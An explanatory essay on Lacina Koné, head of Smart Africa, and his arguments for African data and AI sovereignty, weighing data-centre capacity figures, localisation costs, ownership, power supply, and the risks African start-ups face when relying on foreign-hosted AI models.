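# Lacina Koné on African digital and data sovereignty in the age of AI

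## Koné, Smart Africa and the meaning of data sovereignty

Lacina Koné is an Ivorian telecommunications engineer who has run Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and technology companies, since March 2019. He is a prominent advocate of digital sovereignty for Africa, meaning the ability of a state or group of states to decide how to run the digital infrastructure, data and services it relies on. African governments, banks and hospitals get much of their digital technology from abroad, including cloud storage, office software and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models. Koné argues that Africans should control their own data, keep it on the continent and depend less on foreign suppliers. AI has made the issue more important, because companies use data to build models and then sell access to them.

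Koné has a bachelor's degree in electronics engineering from Ajman University in the United Arab Emirates, a master's in data communication systems from Brunel University in Britain and an MBA from George Washington University in the United States, according to MWC Kigali's conference biography, *Lacina Koné*. He held senior posts at the satellite operator Intelsat and the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. According to the Broadband Commission's *Mr. Lacina Koné*, he then advised Côte d'Ivoire's president from 2011 to 2017 and its prime minister, on digital transformation and public reforms, in 2017 and 2018. (The conference biography gives 2019 as the end of his work for the president.) He was still head of Smart Africa in July 2026, when organisers in Accra announced him as a summit speaker, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to speak at Pan African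 AI Summit* (2026).

### What Smart Africa can and cannot do

Smart Africa began at a summit in Kigali in October 2013. The leaders of Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso adopted a manifesto there, promising to use information technology and cheap broadband to speed up development, according to the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Smart Africa*. African Union (AU) leaders later endorsed the manifesto. According to *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release carried by allAfrica, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board, which also includes the other members' heads of state, an AU commissioner, the head of the UN's telecommunications agency and people from the private sector.

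Companies also sit further down the structure, where private members share the steering committee with ministers. Orange, MTN, Ericsson and Huawei were among those at one committee meeting, according to GSMA's *13th SteerCom of Smart Africa at the Transform Africa Summit, Kigali*. MyJoyOnline reported that Huawei had joined as a "Platinum member" and as the alliance's adviser on information technology. So an organisation that wants Africa to depend less on foreign suppliers has some of those suppliers as members. Koné does not hide this, and he has never argued for doing without them. In African Business' *Africa must invest more in itself, says Smart Africa's Lacina Koné* (2022), he described a division of labour in which Africans adopt foreign hardware and supply the ideas and local expertise themselves. The suppliers' membership is still a reason to ask who will own each part of any Smart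 Africa project.

Koné described Smart Africa's working method to Nourou (2024) in *Africa's Future Depends on Digital Technology*. Each member country picks a flagship project, the secretariat writes a concept note and a master plan, and a pilot follows. If the pilot works, private partners take it over and roll it out. One such project, One Africa Network, aims to abolish roaming charges for Africans who travel between member countries. A newer one will test national AI systems in five countries using technology from MeetKai, an American company, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai launch sovereign AI infrastructure pilot in five African countries* (2026).

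The alliance also drafts policy. A working group led by South Africa produced Smart Africa's *AI for Africa Blueprint* (2022), with support from the German government and with Intel and Microsoft among the contributors. The blueprint makes non-binding policy recommendations to governments. The African Union has a more formal process, in which its Executive Council of ministers adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). A member of Smart Africa's staff contributed to that strategy.

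Smart Africa cannot legislate. National parliaments pass data-protection laws, and national authorities enforce them, though not always. Koné acknowledged this in 2022, when the alliance signed an agreement with the network of African data-protection authorities. Without more capacity for enforcement, he told TechAfrica News (2022), "our laws will remain empty shells". By November 2025 he was making a larger claim, that Smart Africa was "no longer just a consultative alliance" and had become an operational institution (*African artificial intelligence must be inclusive and rooted in our realities*, Africa News Agency). That is a fair description of its projects, but not of its legal powers.

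There is also dispute over how far Smart Africa's role should reach. The alliance of governments, which has no power to make law, commissioned a draft blueprint on internet governance that proposed a Council of African Internet Governance. ICANN, the body that coordinates the world's domain names and internet addresses, had committed $40,000 towards a reference document, as its chief executive acknowledged in a letter (Lindqvist, 2025). People who work on the African internet objected to the proposed council. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) treats the proposal as a more serious problem than Smart Africa's endorsement of candidates for the board of AFRINIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Africa.

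Any figure for the alliance's size needs a date, because its membership has grown. It had 32 member states in the OECD's *Case study* (2021), which Smart Africa's own secretariat wrote, and 40 by the middle of 2024. The latest reliable count is 42, from TechAfrica News' *Estonia and Smart Africa Forge Partnership to Strengthen Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), published in May 2026. The Ghanaian Times printed 31 two months later, but that figure was years out of date. Population figures also vary. Koné gave about 1.2 billion in November 2025 and "over 1.1 billion" in a later interview with the German development agency, GIZ's *The old Africa does not exist anymore*. He was probably rounding differently, but both numbers are too rough for precise calculations.

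### One hospital, four questions

Data sovereignty is narrower than digital sovereignty. It means control over who may hold, use and profit from data, and under whose law. People often confuse it with data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a given territory.

Suppose a public hospital in Abidjan stores its patients' records across town in a data centre owned by an American cloud company. The data is in Côte d'Ivoire, so the hospital would satisfy a law requiring local storage. Ivorian officials can inspect the building, and doctors' requests for records do not have to travel to Europe and back. But if the hospital lets a specialist in Paris open a file, that is a cross-border data flow, a term that covers access from another country as well as the transfer of a copy.

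The company still owns the servers. It can raise its prices, withdraw a service or suspend the account, and the hospital may have no quick way to move years of records elsewhere. Keeping the servers nearby does little to reduce these risks. A contractual right to export the data in a usable format would do more, as would a second supplier.

Ivorian law applies because the hospital and its patients are in Côte d'Ivoire. American law may apply too, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a valid legal order require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. The company might contest the order, and if the hospital alone holds the encryption keys, the company may be able to hand over little except encrypted data. Still, two legal systems can have a claim on the same records in one building. Data can also leave a country and remain largely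 under that country's control. Estonia keeps backups of important state registers in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where a treaty gives the servers protections much like an embassy's.

Who may train AI on the records is a separate question, which depends on the contract, patients' rights and whether anyone enforces either. With permission, or without effective oversight, the company could train a diagnostic model inside the Abidjan data centre and export only the trained model, so no patient's record would cross the border. The hospital might later pay to use that model. BCG's *How Africa can ride the Digital and AI wave* (2026) describes a similar outcome for the whole continent, in which African clinical data, among other things, feeds proprietary models built abroad and the outputs come back under licence. BCG presents this as a scenario, not a measurement of what happens now, but it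 shows why a rule about storage can miss the part of the business that makes the money.

AI sovereignty is the further ability to build, run or choose AI systems without depending on a supplier who can withdraw them or dictate terms. The hospital could fully control its records and still have no AI sovereignty if the only good diagnostic model ran on someone else's machines. To train its own model, it would need compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) needed to train and run AI models. It might instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own machines, and keep both the records and the model in-house.

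Koné moves between these meanings without always saying so. Sometimes he is talking specifically about the location of data centres, but he meant something broader when he told GIZ that a country without "meaningful control" of its data does not own its development path.

### How his emphasis moved before 2025

Koné has published no long treatise on sovereignty. His views are known mostly from short interviews, panel remarks and press reports, in which journalists mix his words with their own. Afrik21's *For Lacina Koné, the future of digital technology and AI lies in Africa*, for example, paraphrases much of a press briefing and gets his first name wrong once. The Africa News Agency interview reads like a translation and calls a free-roaming scheme the "Rooming Free network". The live captions of a June 2025 panel, in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting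 Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), mark some speech only as "non-English". These sources are too imprecise to support an argument that depends on a single word.

The few pieces under Koné's own name are more diplomatic. *Smart Africa's Strategic Role in the EU–Africa Alliance*, an undated op-ed for European readers, describes an Africa "anchored in sovereignty, but open to cooperation". It proposes a Mediterranean "data corridor" with common standards on privacy, security and cross-border flows, and offers Smart Africa's work as a bridge to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Koné was writing for possible partners there, but he was also telling business journalists that African data belonged on African soil.

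That demand is older than the current excitement about AI. The secretariat's 2021 case study for the OECD already counted it as a success that joint bargaining had helped keep African data in Africa instead of sending it through data centres in Europe or the United States, citing better service and lower communication costs. By April 2022 Koné had made it a question of power. He told African Business that Africa controlled only about 1.5% of data, against 70% for the United States and about 22% for China, called this "an issue of sovereignty" and said that it was why Smart Africa was pushing for local data centres and African clouds. He did not explain what "control" meant, and the percentages would vary greatly depending on whether one counted stored files, server ownership or the nationality of users, so they are better read as a complaint that a few countries control most data than as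 statistics.

Six months later, Koné co-authored an op-ed that sounds rather different. *Digital technologies offer new avenues for economic growth in Africa* (Guermazi, Pickel and Koné, 2022) praised the AU's frameworks on data and digital identity for encouraging data sharing and cross-border flows while protecting individual rights. His co-authors came from the World Bank and the German development ministry, which may explain some of its tone. The two positions are compatible if sovereignty applies at the continent's border and data moves freely between the countries inside it, and the op-ed does mention flows for African e-commerce. But Koné did not spell this out in either piece, and a government that wanted to keep its data from its neighbours as well as from California could have quoted the April interview in support.

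In November 2023 he had a different worry, that AI systems knew too little about Africa. In African Business' *AI will benefit Africa more than any other continent*, he predicted that the coming year would produce African datasets, so that the continent would be represented and not "left behind in the AI revolution". He expected much of this material to come from the records people leave when they use online government services in Kenya, Ghana, Benin, Rwanda and Senegal. The interviewer also paraphrases him as naming the GDPR as a good reference point on ownership, privacy and protection. If the paraphrase is accurate, the choice is interesting because the GDPR does not generally require data to stay in Europe. It lets personal data leave when the destination offers adequate protection or the sender provides approved safeguards.

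This worry is in tension with the demand to keep data on African soil. The obvious remedy for models' ignorance of Africa is to let more developers use African data, including the foreign ones who train most of the large models, but the remedy for foreigners profiting from that data is to restrict them. One can try to do both, for example by licensing datasets on terms that bring money or access back. Koné drew part of the necessary distinction in the same interview, separating big technology firms that mine data for advertising from institutions that use it for planning and public services. He did not say which group a foreign company training a Hausa speech model would belong to.

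In early 2024, Koné warned about Africa's continued reliance on foreign-owned platforms and said that African platforms needed an underlying digital identity system. He was speaking at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, in a conversation reported in TechAfrica News' *Transforming Africa*. He reasoned that with a shared system for "know your customer" checks, which banks and phone companies use to establish who somebody is, an African application could sign up customers in several countries without building its own checks in each. In 2022 he had complained that start-ups were relying on mobile numbers to identify customers.

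This argument is persuasive for banking, credit and public services, where a mistaken identity is expensive. It explains less about social media and messaging. Facebook and WhatsApp grew very large in Africa while requiring little more than a phone number or an email address, so the lack of digital identity cannot be the main reason that no African rival did the same. Money and people's preference for networks their friends already use seem likelier reasons. In the 2023 interview, Koné himself had called digital identity "just one piece" of what was needed.

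At the same congress, according to Afrik21, he told reporters that the major international groups would not come to Africa to develop "coding in Wolof", a language of Senegal, or in Bambara, a language of Mali. He saw a market there for local start-ups. If he literally meant that big firms would ignore these languages, he was already wrong. Meta had released a translation model covering both in 2022, and Google Translate had added Bambara the same year. He has a better case if he meant that foreign firms have little reason to build whole services around such languages, with good speech recognition and someone to fix the errors. Including them among the many languages in a translation tool is a much smaller commitment.

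In December 2024, Koné told Nourou that the biggest obstacle to digital growth in Africa was regulation, above all the lack of common rules across the continent, and not a shortage of money. He also said that information, unlike physical resources, "grows when shared". Four months later, African Business published his next interview, *Data is the new oil* (2025), under a headline comparing data to a physical resource and declaring that Africa's data must stay in Africa.

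## The April 2025 call to keep African data in Africa

Koné gave the interview shortly before an AI summit in Kigali. He told African Business that AI depends on large amounts of digital data and that the future of the world "will be based on data capitalisation", so whoever holds the data will get the value. Africa has only 152 of the world's 8,000 data centres, which he called "a real danger". He argued that African data must stay in Africa, in the continent's own data centres, and that governments must harmonise their policies to make that possible.

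Developers do need a great deal of data, and a model trained on little African data will often perform poorly in Africa. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Where Is Africa's Data Actually Being Stored?*, gives the example of a diagnostic tool trained on European health records that may miss patterns specific to people in sub-Saharan Africa, and concludes that the data must stay on African infrastructure. That does not follow, because a developer in Frankfurt could improve the tool with a good set of Ghanaian records, and a developer in Accra would need the same records to do so.

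The comparison with oil is more problematic. Nigeria has one barrel fewer after selling a barrel of crude, but a Lagos bank that sends a copy of its transaction records to Dublin still has the records, and ten companies could use them at once. So exporting data does not deplete Africa's supply, and keeping a copy at home doesn't stop a foreign company from using a copy it already has. Data is also much less interchangeable than oil. For example, a billion video clicks can't replace a few thousand labelled X-rays of tuberculosis patients.

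Koné could reply that Africa loses bargaining power. A ministry with the only good set of soil records can charge for access or ask for a share in the resulting product, but it loses that advantage once copies are circulating. This is probably the best reading of the slogan, but it is an argument for enforceable licences. As with the Abidjan hospital's records, storing the data locally does not provide those licences.

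### Counting buildings and counting megawatts

Koné said that Africa has 1.9% of the world's data centres. He gave no source, and other counts differ. Data Center Map's *Africa Data Centers*, a commercial directory, lists 261 sites in 43 countries. Xalam Analytics' *The State of African Digital Infrastructure* (2025) counts about 200, excluding centres that banks and phone companies run for themselves. Nairametrics' *Top 15 African countries with the most data centres in 2026* (2026) cites an IMF count of about 160 in sub-Saharan Africa alone, although the article's fifteen national figures add up to 186. The article also gives the region 5.5% of the world's sites, which would put the world total below 3,000.

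Koné's 152 is a reasonable rough count, but the number of data centres is a poor guide to a continent's computing capacity, because one centre may draw less than a megawatt (MW) and another several hundred. The industry therefore usually measures capacity by the power available to the computers. In *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics*, Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues (2025) expect about two-thirds of new African centres to be smaller than 50 MW, and about two-thirds of new centres elsewhere to be larger. Xalam's figures average about 2.5 MW per African site, and only about 1 MW outside South Africa.

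On this measure Africa has about 0.6% of the world's capacity. The estimate comes from the Africa Data Centres Association, the industry's trade body, and is cited in *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Koné's number therefore makes the continent's position look about three times better than it is.

Estimates in megawatts also conflict, partly because they cover different things. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* gives a figure from an official at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-investment arm. Financial Afrik published a much higher figure without a source.

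| Estimate | Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Africa Data Centres Association, in Mzekandaba | 360 MW, early 2026 | Active capacity across Africa |
| Xalam Analytics | About 500 MW, January 2025 | Commercial centres only, counting space in use or ready to lease |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Under 500 MW, 2025 | Installed capacity in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa |
| IFC official, in The Guardian Nigeria | About 500 MW, early 2026 | Total installed capacity |
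| Financial Afrik | 780 MW, 2025 | Installed energy capacity, which may include cooling |

The world totals are also uncertain. Mzekandaba gives global active capacity as 5.5 gigawatts (GW), which would make Africa's share 6.5%. The association's 0.6% would require a total of about 60 GW. The Guardian Nigeria gives 122 GW, which would make the IFC official's 500 MW 0.4% of the world's capacity, not the 1% the article gives. Still, dividing either 360 or 500 MW by either 60 or 122 GW gives a share between 0.3% and 0.8%, so "below 1%" is fairly safe.

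The disagreement over South Africa is harder to explain. Xalam Analytics' *South Africa Data Center Market Briefing* (2025) puts the country's live capacity at 350 MW, or 70% of the continent's total. Onyeagoro, using the 360 MW figure for all of Africa, places nearly half of it in South Africa, or less than 180 MW. Xalam counts vacant space that is ready to lease and some centres that the big cloud companies built for themselves, so the association may be using a narrower definition. By these estimates, South Africa has between nearly half and 70% of Africa's capacity but about 3% of its population, so a new data hall in Johannesburg would raise the African total but do little for Conakry.

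Onyeagoro puts current demand at nearly 1,000 MW, far above existing capacity, while Jayaram and colleagues put it at about 400 MW, rising to between 1,500 and 2,200 MW by 2030. Onyeagoro's figure looks like an old target. The yearbook African Wireless Communications had earlier estimated that Africa needed up to 1,000 MW and 700 facilities, partly to match South Africa's density of capacity. That estimate is a useful benchmark for planners, but it doesn't measure how much capacity customers are ready to pay for.

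A good deal of Africa's data centre space is idle. Outside South Africa, only about a third of built capacity is live or fully fitted out, according to Wolfenden (2026), in *Africa's Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment*. Some of this is deliberate, because developers build for the next 10 or 20 years and fit out halls in stages. But many African organisations still choose to host their data in Frankfurt or Dublin, where power is reliable and the large cloud platforms are close by. Onyeagoro cites estimates that more than 80% of African data is hosted abroad. (TeleGeography's *Introducing the 2024 Africa Telecommunications Map* gives a similar figure, 81%, but for the share of Africa's international bandwidth that connects to Europe, not for data storage.) Koné's interview treats the problem as a shortage of data centres, but there are also too few customers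 who find the existing ones good enough and can afford them.

Even completing every announced project would do little to raise Africa's share of global capacity. The association expects African capacity to reach about 1.2 GW by 2030, while capacity worldwide roughly quadruples.

### How Koné would get them built

Smart Africa had a plan for this three years before the interview. It wanted about $2.1 billion for energy-efficient data centres and cloud services in selected member states, according to *Smart Africa Seeking to Raise $2.1 Billion* (Ranjan, 2022). Djibouti led the project. The centres would rent space to many customers without favouring any one network operator. Smart Africa hoped they would bring content closer to African users, lower its cost and make data-protection rules easier to implement. It sought grants, part 
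ners' investments and other finance from inside and outside Africa. The request was very large compared with the nearly $2.6 billion that Xalam estimates African data-centre companies spent on construction in the five years to 2025.

It is unclear how much of the $2.1 billion Smart Africa raised, or whether it built anything with the money. Kassouwi (2024) reported in *Djibouti to Build Second Data Center in Partnership with PAIX* that the developer PAIX and Djibouti's sovereign fund had announced a data centre of up to 5 MW in May 2024, when the country had one in operation, dating from 2013. They hoped to finish the first phase by 2026. *Carrier-neutral data centre service comes to Djibouti* (African Business, 2025), apparently about the same project, gave a timetable of 12 to 18 months for the first phases. PAIX and the fund own the venture, so it is not evidence that Smart Africa's fundraising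 worked.

By 2025 Koné was asking for "AI-native" data centres, arguing that conventional ones might not support Africa's growing use of AI. He made this case to Benamara (2025) in *Smart Africa on Harmonizing Connectivity, AI, and Investment for Africa's Digital Future*. Wojtek Piorko of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, told Onyeagoro that some African facilities still supply two or three kilowatts to each rack of servers, whereas AI needs more than fifty. This engineering difference supports Koné's case and partly answers the point about idle halls, since many of them could not run AI chips without new power and cooling systems.

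He told Benamara that private money should come first because "it's a business. It's not a charity." Governments should write clear rules, provide safeguards and spend their own money mainly on connecting people whom the market leaves out. He also said, too confidently, that private companies were "bound to invest in infrastructure" whether or not governments acted. Xalam finds that investors in African digital infrastructure generally want annual returns of 15 to 25%, while Jayaram and colleagues estimate that leading operators in East Africa make 8 to 15%. The two measures of return differ, but the gap is wide enough to make an investor hesitate. His advice to governments is better founded, because IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* finds that projects cluster in places with reliable power, good fibre, finance and predictable regulation.

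Public lenders already carry part of the risk. In Xalam's sample of 30 African digital-infrastructure deals from 2019 to 2024, private equity supplied 41% of the funds and development banks 25%. The IFC lent $100 million to Raxio, which is building data centres from Ethiopia to Angola, according to Zawya's *World Bank backs Africa digital data push with $100mln Raxio deal*. This mix of public and private money, often called blended finance, fits Koné's "private sector-first" approach only if one accepts that private investors may want a public lender beside them. Mobile operators are another possible source of funds. Orange and MTN are already members of Smart Africa, but operators so far account for less than 5% of live data-centre capacity in South Africa, the biggest market.

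Koné made his most practical suggestion in November 2025, when he told young innovators at Smart Africa's summit in Guinea that the next summit should showcase applications hosted in Conakry's new data centre, according to a sponsored press release, 35Nord's *Guinea at the heart of Africa's digital transformation* (2025). Guinea had opened the centre two months earlier. It is the country's first at Tier III, an industry grade for sites that can stay online during maintenance. Koné's suggestion would bring users to an existing data centre, and much of the continent's capacity lacks users. A few applications would be a small start, though, and their developers would still need affordable prices and dependable service after the summit.

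### Ownership, cost and power

The Conakry centre is also a good example of why a data centre's location says little about who controls it. Wolfenden (2025) reported in *Guinea Launches National Domain ".gn" and Unveils First Tier III Data Center* that Huawei, Orange Guinea and the World Bank were among the partners the government thanked for supporting that day's projects. Their support does not show that any of them controls the centre, but a state can own a building and still depend on a foreign supplier to keep it running. The Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* makes this objection about both Chinese suppliers, whom Chinese law can compel to help with intelligence work, and American suppliers, who are subject to the CLOUD Act.

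Private investment in data centres has gone furthest in South Africa, where ownership is now mostly foreign. Affiliates of global data-centre companies control nearly three-quarters of the live capacity that operators rent out there, according to Xalam. The French Treasury's *Panorama du secteur des data centers en Afrique du Sud* describes how local companies led the early growth and global ones gradually bought them. Koné wants Africa to have its own data centres and wants private investors to go first, but he has not said what should happen when the investor with the most money is American. He told GIZ that partnership must mean "co-creation, co-investment, shared governance". To bind anyone, that principle would need to become a minimum African shareholding or a rule about who holds the encryption keys.

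One reply is that ownership matters less than he implies. Lawrence Zhang, a Canadian policy expert whom the institute cites, favours strong contracts, encryption and procurement rules, which cost much less than buildings. A Semafor column similarly argues that governments can let private partners build as long as the state decides how systems work and what data they collect. This is persuasive for stored records. Encryption does less for AI, because most models have to read data unencrypted while they process it, and a contract protects customers only as far as they can enforce it against a much larger company. African operators offer another option. ST Digital, which already had a centre in Cameroon, planned to open one near Abidjan in late 2025, but an industry expert asked Financial Afrik how many public bodies or start-ups could afford such services.

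Cost is the main economic objection to requiring local storage. In an interview published by the Global Economic Governance Programme at Oxford, the researcher Bulelani Jili calls data localisation a protectionist measure that benefits a small number of data-centre owners and employees. Other businesses may lose access to data or have to pay for storage in every country where they operate. Jayaram and colleagues also find that separate national rules raise costs and prevent operators from building at a larger scale.

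There is also an economic case for local hosting. It saves on international transit fees and shortens delays for users. It may also help with currency problems. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* describes foreign-exchange restrictions that limit access to cloud services in Ethiopia, and a local provider could accept local currency, though it would still have to import its chips, some of which cost as much as $40,000 each. The data-centre association adds that clear localisation rules make demand predictable, which makes projects easier to finance. That is probably true, but the association represents businesses that would gain customers required to host locally, and someone would have to pay the higher cost of that hosting.

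Koné answers the part of this objection about fragmentation. He told African Business that Africa "must be seen as a vast market". Common rules would let one data centre serve several countries, provided that governments accept storage in a neighbour's territory as storage "in Africa". He has no comparable answer for the hospital or start-up that would pay more at home than in Dublin. Customers do not need a rule to make them use a local service that is better or cheaper, so a rule matters most when the local service is worse or more expensive. Imposing that burden may be justified for tax files or identity records, but it is much harder to justify for a clothing shop's website.

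Electricity may be the hardest constraint. A 50 MW data centre campus would use nearly 1% of Nigeria's peak generating capacity, Onyeagoro reports. According to IMF figures in Nairametrics, 86% of Nigerian firms own or share a backup generator. Electricity supply now limits new African data centres more than fibre does, according to Algerian Radio's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026). When GIZ's interviewer pointed out that more than 40% of Africans have no electricity, Koné said energy and digital expansion were a "twin transition" and must advance in parallel.

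The best support for this comes from Kenya. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have planned a 100 MW geothermal-powered campus near Naivasha, which the IMF treats as evidence that one large customer can make a power project viable where scattered households could not. The World Economic Forum adds that data centres have not yet overwhelmed African grids, so there is time to adapt the grids. The law may also have to change, because in many African countries a private generator cannot easily sell to a private buyer over the public grid. Raxio's chief executive asks for reform in Semafor's *Africa's data center growth needs power sector overhaul*. Koné's phrase is compatible with all of this, but it does not cover the case in which there is not enough electricity for both the data centre and the town next to it.

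Debt is a related worry. Servers and chips need replacing every few years, unlike a road or a dam, and the Institute for Security Studies doubts that governments short of cash can keep paying for them while health and education also need money. Koné's preference for private investment partly addresses this, since taxpayers need not cover a company's losses, but many national data centres are public projects. Mauritania built its own with a €15 million loan from the European Investment Bank, according to EEAS's *Construction of a Datacenter in Nouakchott, Mauritania* (2025). A loan of that size is a manageable risk, but it would be a gamble to borrow for a large AI campus with no committed customers.

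African savings could replace some of the foreign money. Semafor's column puts the continent's domestic capital at $4.4 trillion, more than $2 trillion of it with institutions such as pension funds, against a need of up to $20 billion for data centres. That is about 1% of what the institutions manage. Using African savings would also help with the ownership problem, which Koné's general appeals to private investors do not. But pension funds have to protect people's retirement savings, and Jayaram and colleagues find that some African centres use only about 40% of their capacity and that overbuilding can push returns below zero. They suggest that governments could act as anchor tenants, large customers whose steady rent makes a project safe enough for others to finance. A government that wants its pension funds to invest in a local data centre could start by moving its own records there.

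## The June 2025 warning about AI models hosted abroad

Two months after discussing where Africa stores its data in the African Business interview, Koné warned about where its start-ups run their AI models. He was speaking on a panel in Norway on 26 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. The moderator had asked how to make AI strengthen democracy in Africa. Koné said that more than 1,000 African start-ups were downloading models every day from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, and training them on servers outside the continent. According to the forum's captions, he added that "once you train the server, you can never get the information back again".

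The captions are imperfect, and in a second machine transcript of the Internet Governance Forum session, the start-ups download "the API". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, so a start-up that uses OpenAI's API never has a copy of the model. This version makes more sense for OpenAI, which did not let anyone download its frontier models. DeepSeek offered both an online service and open weights.

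Koné gave no source for the figure of 1,000. It is probably far too low for African start-ups that send questions to foreign models, since any company with a ChatGPT-based customer-service bot would count. It may be too high for start-ups that train models every day, which is expensive and rarely necessary. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* gives a firmer number for one small group, the 130 African start-ups that have used chips in Italy's Leonardo supercomputer and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. They got access through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a programme that Italy runs with the UN's development agency. So African companies do train models abroad, as Koné said.

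### One start-up, three ways to use a foreign model

In his warning, Koné does not distinguish between three ways of using a foreign model that carry quite different risks: sending questions to it, training it further on the provider's servers, and downloading it. Suppose a start-up in Dakar runs an advice line for pregnant women and has transcripts of 5,000 conversations in Wolof between callers and midwives. It wants AI to draft the midwives' replies.

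The easiest method is to send each caller's question to OpenAI through the API, which passes it to a server abroad and returns an answer in seconds. The exchange does not change the model, but OpenAI may keep a copy. Under its standard terms when Koné spoke, OpenAI would not train on API customers' data without their agreement, but could keep most requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A month earlier, though, a New York court had ordered it to preserve logs it would normally delete, as possible evidence in an American newspaper's copyright lawsuit. The order covered most API customers and stayed in force until September, so Senegalese women's questions about their pregnancies could have stayed on file for longer than 30 days.

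Consumer services had looser terms. OpenAI could train on conversations in free ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and DeepSeek's online service stored data in China and could use it to improve its models. If a midwife pasted a caller's story into one of these services, it might become training data for a general model. Koné is largely right that the information could never be taken back, because the only sure way to remove one person's details from a trained model is to train it again without them, and a developer is unlikely to do that for a clinic in Dakar. Those details could also reach other people. In 2021, researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training data.

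The start-up might improve the model's Wolof by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The start-up uploads the 5,000 conversations, and the provider trains a private version of the model. Normally the customer can delete the uploaded file and the private version, and the general model that everyone else uses stays the same. The start-up can therefore undo this training if the provider does what it promises. It also still has its original transcripts.

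But a customer usually cannot take its fine-tuned model elsewhere, because the weights stay on the provider's machines. When OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, customers' fine-tuned versions stopped working too. The Dakar start-up could use its transcripts to train a replacement, but it would have to pay for the work and repeat the safety testing. This comes closest to the dependence Koné described, although the start-up would keep its information and lose only its investment.

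Alternatively, the start-up could download an open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and run it on a computer in Dakar. DeepSeek would then receive none of the callers' words. If fine-tuning went badly, the start-up could delete the result and go back to the original file, which nobody can withdraw remotely. The main obstacle is the computer, because DeepSeek's largest models of 2025 needed a server with about eight high-end chips, and the versions small enough for one chip were weaker. If the start-up rented a server from Amazon in Ireland, its data would be abroad again and Amazon could suspend its account. CIPESA (2025), a digital-policy organisation based in Uganda, reported that the African company Cassava Technologies planned to offer AI computing in South Africa from June 2025, and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Using this service would still send the callers' data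 out of Senegal, but would keep it in Africa.

None of this addresses cultural bias, which Koné raised first. He said that if outsiders train AI on Africa's more than 2,000 languages, their speakers will be exposed to the outsiders' biases. A model trained on little Wolof will misinterpret callers just as often whether it runs in Dakar or Hangzhou. Fine-tuning it on the midwives' conversations would help, so the start-up has good reason to do the sort of training Koné warned about, as long as it can keep the resulting model.

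### When a supplier has to withdraw

A year after the panel, the US government gave African developers a more immediate reason to worry about depending on AI models hosted abroad. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which develops Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

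If the Dakar start-up had built its service on one of Anthropic's two models, it would have lost access to that model for nearly three weeks. A second model would have helped, but an African data centre would not, because Anthropic had to withdraw the models themselves. A company that only sends questions through an API can often switch suppliers in days if it has already tested an alternative, which a health service should do anyway in case of outages or price rises. Replacing a fine-tuned model would take longer.

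Open weights are the best protection against this kind of order, and the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. They are some months behind the best closed American models, which is a small disadvantage for drafting replies to routine questions about pregnancy. If their developers stopped publishing new versions, the start-up could keep using the model it had, though it would become dated. Koné mentioned DeepSeek and OpenAI as examples of the same problem, which is fair for DeepSeek's online service, but its downloadable models are closer to a solution.

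### Useful AI still needs chips

Koné told the forum that Africa wanted the most useful AI, not the most powerful, for agriculture, healthcare and education. His reason was that Africa had gained about 1.05 billion people since 1980, a figure close to UN estimates, while the number of schools and hospitals had not grown at the same rate. AI that works in local languages could give people some of the teaching and advice they now lack. He dismissed the objection that only 40% of Africans use the internet, saying "That's not the question". But the benefits depend at least partly on access, because someone with no connection cannot reach a model in a data centre. A telephone line like the one in Dakar would reach more people than an app.

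Kate Kallot, who founded the data company Amini, made a similar case two weeks later in a speech recorded in Digital Watch's *AI in Africa* (2025). Kallot wanted smaller models suited to local conditions and said that not every country had to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure. Amini was equipping Barbados with a very small data centre that runs on renewable energy. Kallot's best example of useful technology was M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that began in Kenya in 2007. M-Pesa's servers were in Germany until 2015, which weakens the case that useful services need local servers.

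How powerful an AI system needs to be depends on the job. A small model can be very good at a narrow task, such as transcribing Wolof or spotting disease on a leaf. DeepLeaf, a start-up in the UNDP programme, does the latter for farmers. But if a pregnant woman describes an unusual combination of symptoms, the model with the most medical knowledge may well be the most useful. Useful small models are also often built from models that someone else paid a lot to develop. Nigeria's N-ATLAS, for example, is Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with further training on Nigerian languages.

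*GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched a project in July 2026 to extend Nigeria's language-model template to other countries. The project is close to what Koné asked for, and sharing the work makes sense because languages such as Hausa and Yoruba cross national borders.

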